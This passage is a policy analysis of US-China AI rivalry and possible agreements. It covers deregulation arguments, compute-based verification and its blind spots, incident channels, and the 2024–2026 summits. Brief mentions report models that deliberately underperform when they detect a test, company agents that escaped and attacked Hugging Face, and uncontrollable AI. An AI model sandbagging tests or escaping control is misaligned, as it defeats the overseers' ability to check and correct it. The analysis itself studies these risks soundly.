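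This reading makes it less likely that China would follow an American slowdown voluntarily. If officials in Beijing see the slowdown as a trick to keep them behind, they have good reason to use the time to catch up. The chip controls that let the United States slow down safely therefore make China less willing to join in. China might still agree, however. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in September that the two governments should start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI, since it would be foolish not to try.

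### Whether dropping rules buys a lead

Some Americans use China as a reason to remove safety rules altogether. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real and asks whether deregulation helps to win it. He says it would help only if the resulting lead lasted, the rules had seriously slowed the country down, and the country ended up more secure.

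Abiri thinks it fails all three. Citing Stanford's AI Index, he says the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead gained from deregulation would soon disappear. He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. His main evidence comes from environmental regulation, where a review of the evidence found that rules had little effect on competitiveness. He also expects deregulation to harm security at every stage. In the near term it would leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation, later it would put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually it would lead companies to deploy AI they can't control. Rivals and criminals would get many of the same dangerous abilities, because AI spreads quickly.

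The best reply is that a lead lasts longer if the government protects it. Anthropic argues that the United States can lock in its lead by restricting chips and distillation, so how fast Chinese companies have caught up depends partly on American policy. Abiri's percentages are also a weak measure of dangerous abilities, on which Chinese models trail by more. And if AI is about to speed up its own development, even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal while it lasts.

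This reply seriously weakens Abiri's claim that leads can't last. It gives little support to deregulation, because chip controls protect a lead without removing any safety rules, and a longer lead leaves more time for precautions. Abiri's evidence on how much rules slow companies is weaker, since car emissions standards are a poor guide to the effect of testing a frontier model. But rules would have to slow American companies a great deal to lose them the race. If testing and audits slowed American companies by 5% and Chinese companies kept their full pace, a seven-month lead would last 140 months, or more than 11 years. Chinese companies already have to pass government tests before they offer a chatbot to the public, and they have stayed within months of American companies that don't have to.

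## What a state-led race means for agreements between Washington and Beijing

If Americans want to slow down for longer than their lead lasts, they need China to slow down too, which requires an agreement. An agreement could be as modest as a promise to warn each other of accidents or as ambitious as a joint limit on how large a model anyone may train. Either way, each government has to make its own companies comply and convince the other government that they do.

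### What state control does to a Chinese promise

If the two governments agreed to limit the size of new models, Chinese officials could pass the limit on to a few dozen developers within days, much as the industry ministry called in about 60 companies after the Xiaomi crash. A developer that disobeyed would risk its permission to operate and could expect little help from a court. China has used this kind of power to meet American requests in other fields. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September Washington welcomed new Chinese export controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl.

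The same power lets Beijing take back a promise. It could exempt a military laboratory without a legislative vote, and no Chinese newspaper could safely report the exemption. Foreigners would also learn little from Chinese regulators, who answer to the same leadership that made the promise. When state testers found high risks in Chinese models, for example, they withheld most of the models' names.

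Beijing might also mean to keep a promise and fail, because it depends on provinces that have their own interests. This happened with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. China was supposed to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions had been rising again for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Some factories had apparently kept using the gas because it was cheap. Beijing at first disputed the scale of the problem but also cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply.

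That story is an encouraging sign that Beijing can enforce a rule once it decides to. But foreigners discovered the violation because the gas drifted to monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and a training run releases nothing as distinctive into the air. A city with a half-empty data centre would also have good reason to rent it to a company that wanted to train a model without being noticed.

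### What an American president can promise

An American president has less power over companies than Beijing does. The Commerce Department used its export powers to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but to limit what a company trains for its own use in the United States, a president would probably need a law from Congress, which the company could challenge in court. The White House Accord avoids this problem because it is voluntary, but that also makes it a poor basis for promises to China.

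A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so presidents often make agreements on their own authority, and later presidents can drop them. Barack Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015. Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying.

The U.S.-China AI talks that began in 2024 did not survive the change of president, and neither did the State Department post that helped lead them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), someone who took part in the handover recalls urging Trump's team to continue the talks, but says the team was not interested.

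Xi has no term limit, so a promise he wants to keep could last longer than an American one. In Shenzhen in November, Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, assured Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

American promises are easier to check than Chinese ones, though. Employees of AI companies publish letters about their fears, journalists look for violations, and California's SB 53 covers even models that companies use only internally. These checks might not expose a classified government project. So Beijing has some reason to doubt that an American promise will last, and Washington has some reason to doubt that China is keeping its promises.

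### What each side could check

Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, would have to suit what the agreement limits. The main options differ a good deal in how much they ask of the country under inspection:

| Check | What it reveals | What it misses | How intrusive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Hardly at all; often needs no permission |
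| Chip inventories | How many chips a country has declared, and where | Smuggled and undeclared chips | Moderately; needs factory records and visits |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a company trained what it said it trained | Anything on undeclared chips | Very; inspectors may see a company's secrets |
| Model tests | What a particular model can do | Models kept back, and models that hide their abilities | Slightly for published models, very for private ones |
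| Incident reports | Accidents that the other side admits | Accidents it conceals or hasn't noticed | Slightly |

Chips are the natural place to start, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them and few factories can make them. The amount of calculation in a training run is

*C* = *N* × *r* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* is how many calculations each can do per second, *u* is the share of that speed the company achieves in practice, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds.

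Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁷ calculations (an invented limit). An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit calculations a second, and a company might achieve 40% of that. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would then take almost a year to reach the limit. A hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 would take about eight years. Foreign analysts could easily overlook the hidden site, because at Horinger's efficiency it would draw about 21 megawatts, which a large factory might also use. Missing it would matter little with a limit of 10²⁷, but if the limit were 10²⁶, the site could break it in less than ten months.

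Better training methods would make small sites more dangerous over time. If new methods halved the computation needed for training every year, then after three years the hidden site could match today's 10²⁷-operation run in one year instead of eight. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit and looking for smaller sites, so a long agreement would be harder to check than a short one.

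Satellites can show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not which chips are inside, so the two sides would need inventories. Inspectors could count new chips fairly easily as they leave a handful of factories, but chips already in circulation would be harder to count. Epoch AI's range for the computing power smuggled into China is so wide that the United States doesn't know the amount to within a factor of five. The amount in the middle estimate would fill eight data centres like Horinger. For a complete inventory, Chinese companies would have to admit to having these chips, and they would be unlikely to do that without a promise that Washington wouldn't punish them or their suppliers.

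### Inside the data centre

Even a perfect inventory of chips wouldn't show what they were doing. Power use gives some clues, because thousands of chips work in step during an ordinary training run, whereas the load from serving customers rises and falls with the time of day. But training a reasoning model consists largely of having a model write answers and grading them, which looks much more like serving customers.

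Researchers have proposed a closer check, in which a company would save copies of its model at intervals during training and record the data it used in between. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random and repeat the calculations on machines they trust to see whether they produce the next saved copy. They could also sample random stretches of a chip's time to see whether it was doing the declared work. If a site spent 5% of its time on undeclared work, checking 60 stretches would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. At 1%, the probability would fall to about 45%.

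To repeat a calculation, inspectors need the model's weights, training data and code, which American companies accuse Chinese ones of trying to obtain. Special hardware could in principle make the comparison and show inspectors only whether the results matched. But both governments would have to trust that hardware, and Chinese officials already worry about the security of American chips. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted government support for tools that would make a verified slowdown possible, so it is too early to count on having them.

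Model tests show directly whether a model can, for example, break into a power company, which matters more than how many chips trained it. But a company can submit a weaker version or withhold its best model, and some models deliberately do worse when they detect a test. Testers also have to keep some details secret, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain useful instructions.

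American officials currently have a better view of Chinese AI than Chinese officials have of American AI. The Americans can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it for as long as they like without asking anyone, which Chinese officials can't do with Claude or GPT. If Beijing used its new export controls to stop companies from publishing weights, Washington would lose one of its best sources of information about Chinese AI, but it would also have fewer uncontrolled models to worry about.

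### Accidents that look like attacks

Incident reports could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, though they can't show that either country is limiting its AI. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had hacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have seen an intrusion coming from American computers and might well have taken it for a deliberate attack.

A warning from Washington would help, but how much depends on whether Beijing believed it. Suppose Chinese officials at first see a 20% chance that the intrusion is an accident. They think Washington would report a real accident 90% of the time, and would falsely claim an accident after 30% of deliberate attacks. (All these figures are invented.) After a warning, the chance that it was an accident is

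(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

Without a warning, the chance that the incident was an accident falls to about 3%. If Washington sent a warning along with computer logs so detailed that it could fake them after only 3% of deliberate attacks, that chance would rise to 88%. So the channel would be much more useful if the two sides had agreed in advance on what evidence to send.

A delay in reporting an incident can also mislead the other government. An American company may not know for days that its agents have escaped, and Chinese officials might mistake the delay for guilt. In China, someone in a company or province would first have to pass the bad news upwards, and the aftermath of the Wenzhou crash suggests this might not happen quickly.

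There is also a risk that one government won't answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Routine messages about small incidents might build that habit.

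### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The senior director for technology on the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

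The delegations reflected different ideas of what the talks were for. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's science and industry ministries, economic planners and internet regulator played only a supporting role. Chinese officials seemed to regard AI much as they had regarded climate change, as a subject where cooperation could steady the whole relationship. American officials wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If Beijing sees the talks as part of the general relationship, a quarrel about something else could easily end them. In July 2024, for instance, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

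In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the new talks began.

The sentence from Lima covers only the decision to launch, so either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or to advise the person who decides. It includes no inspections, and it is hard to imagine any that a nuclear power would accept. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision, so both probably gave up little by making the promise. But officials on both sides can cite it if their own armed forces propose more automation.

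### China's plan for global rules

China has also proposed global arrangements. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The plan calls for joint work on risk assessment and testing, and for ways to share information about threats. It also devotes much space to infrastructure, open-source models and help for developing countries. It sets no limit on how capable a model may become and gives nobody the right to inspect data centres.

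Xi promoted the proposed organisation again at a summit in South Korea that November, but it hasn't visibly become part of the talks with the United States. Xinhua, the state news agency, doesn't mention it in its short report of the two countries' September 2026 agreement or in its account of the November summit. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that in September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun instead spoke of giving the United Nations a central role. An organisation in Shanghai could help countries agree on test methods, but many could join it without bringing China and the United States any closer to inspecting each other.

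### The three summits of 2026

The bilateral talks revived because an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May, the officials quietly discussed an emergency channel. At the summit, the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* identified Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the likely leader of the American side. It also quoted the consultant Paul Triolo, who expected the first session to produce little more than basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model.

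In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published what they had agreed on.

The American version is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its terms, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets them beside the Chinese ones:

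| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

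The two texts match closely, which suggests officials negotiated the wording. The White House said the presidents had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference hardly matters for now, since the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, but it could cause confusion if the two sides ever discussed a limit on superintelligence in the stronger sense. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also reported an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

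In these texts the two countries agree to talk and to warn each other, but they don't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or promise to change how anyone develops AI. By mid-November neither side had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

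Bessent also wanted later talks to cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful, but sharing a test method is a much smaller step than letting the other side test a private model.

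### What each side says it agreed to in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, and this time the two sides' accounts differ a great deal. Trump spoke of joint guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" and adds that the presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI "always" under human control, but doesn't present this as something the two men agreed on. The "action plan" they agreed to draw up is for the relationship as a whole.

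The American and Chinese accounts also differ on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC after returning home that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Xinhua doesn't mention the subject. Beijing may have agreed privately and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as a commitment. Until a Chinese official confirms the agreement, it seems best to treat Bessent's statement as an American report of a conversation.

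Bessent also left the scope open. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" and then of AI not acting alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks out and attacks a single truck would break a rule covering any military decision, but probably not one covering only major actions. Being "involved" could mean choosing the target or just pressing a button when the machine recommends an attack. A promise this vague would be very hard to break, so it would reassure nobody in a crisis.

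On the day Trump talked about guardrails, he rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants a few private understandings with Xi and no international body. But in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to stay ahead, and neither he nor Trump has suggested that the two countries slow down together.

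### Whether the talks help Beijing play for time

Some Americans suspect that China holds talks to gain time. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Xi's diplomacy in May as an attempt to extend the trade truce, put off new tariffs and export controls, and win "more time and strategic space". CSIS was writing about US-China relations in general. In AI, the suspicion is that Washington will hold back while Chinese companies catch up.

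So far Beijing has gained little from the AI talks in this way. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, and nothing in the September texts slows American companies. Washington may have held back other restrictions to preserve good relations, and outsiders seldom learn about measures a government decides not to take. But the trade truce would explain that restraint at least as well as the AI talks would.

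The suspicion that Beijing wants delay would be much more serious if the two countries agreed to stop training larger models. China could then gain by using hidden chips while American companies obeyed the law, and the United States could gain from a secret project. Before taking that risk, Washington could test Beijing's intentions by asking for a small concession that can be checked, such as a list of China's largest data centres. The United States would have to offer its own list in return. If Chinese officials kept accepting meetings but refused every such request, that would be fairly strong evidence that they want delay.

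*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes a similar view of the May summit. It argues that the rivalry hasn't changed and that future meetings will serve to limit risks and test commitments. That is a reason to start with small promises.

### How much distrust matters

Washington and Beijing have plenty of distrust to overcome. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists disputes from shortly before their friendly meeting in May. Besides making its accusations of AI theft, Washington had sanctioned Chinese companies over satellite images that helped Iran hit American forces. Beijing had told its companies to disobey American sanctions on oil refineries.

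Chinese writers blame the United States for much of the rivalry. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in a state magazine, describes it as a security dilemma, fed by American restrictions as well as Chinese advances. The article recommends incident reporting and a shared understanding of where humans must stay in control. In its account of the September summit, the presidents wanted their countries to use their strengths together "rather than guard against each other". That is hard to reconcile with verification, which requires each country to guard against cheating by the other.

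Other people who work on these talks don't think trust has to come first. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman, a participant, describes Brookings' seven-year unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University as based on mutual interest rather than trust. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues from the Tsinghua side that practical cooperation should go on alongside competition. Another Tsinghua scholar, quoted by aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow steps such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and common definitions. She too fears that one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack.

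The Cold War shows that rivals can reach agreements without trusting each other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after they nearly went to war over Cuba. They later agreed to inspect each other's missiles because neither would take the other's word. The record between the United States and China is more mixed. In 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. A forbidden AI training run would be harder to detect than hacking, because nobody outside the data centre would notice it the way a victim can notice a break-in.

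Distrust seems a poor explanation for the lack of small agreements, such as one on reporting accidents, because a country gains something from reporting an accident even if its rival hides the next one. It seems to better explain the lack of large agreements, because a country that stops training could lose its lead if its rival cheats, and the tools for detecting cheating aren't ready. The more immediate obstacle to a joint slowdown may be that neither government wants one. Trump wants to stay ahead, and Beijing has rejected American calls to slow down.

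Disputes over chips could delay even the modest agenda. Brookings lists export controls, open-source models and China's access to American models among the questions the talks have yet to settle. Beijing wants looser export controls, while Washington relies on strict ones to keep its lead. If American negotiators refuse to discuss the controls, they can still make progress on incidents, but they can't offer to loosen them, which is what China most wants in return for inspections.

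### The G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) dates the summit to 14 and 15 December and lists support for "super intelligence" and digital innovation among its themes. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that Trump said Xi will attend. In July, the headline of Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) had already presented the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

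Trade will probably take up much of the two sides' time. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. On AI, the most useful result would be procedural, such as a joint text that names the offices at each end of the incident channel and defines what they have to report.
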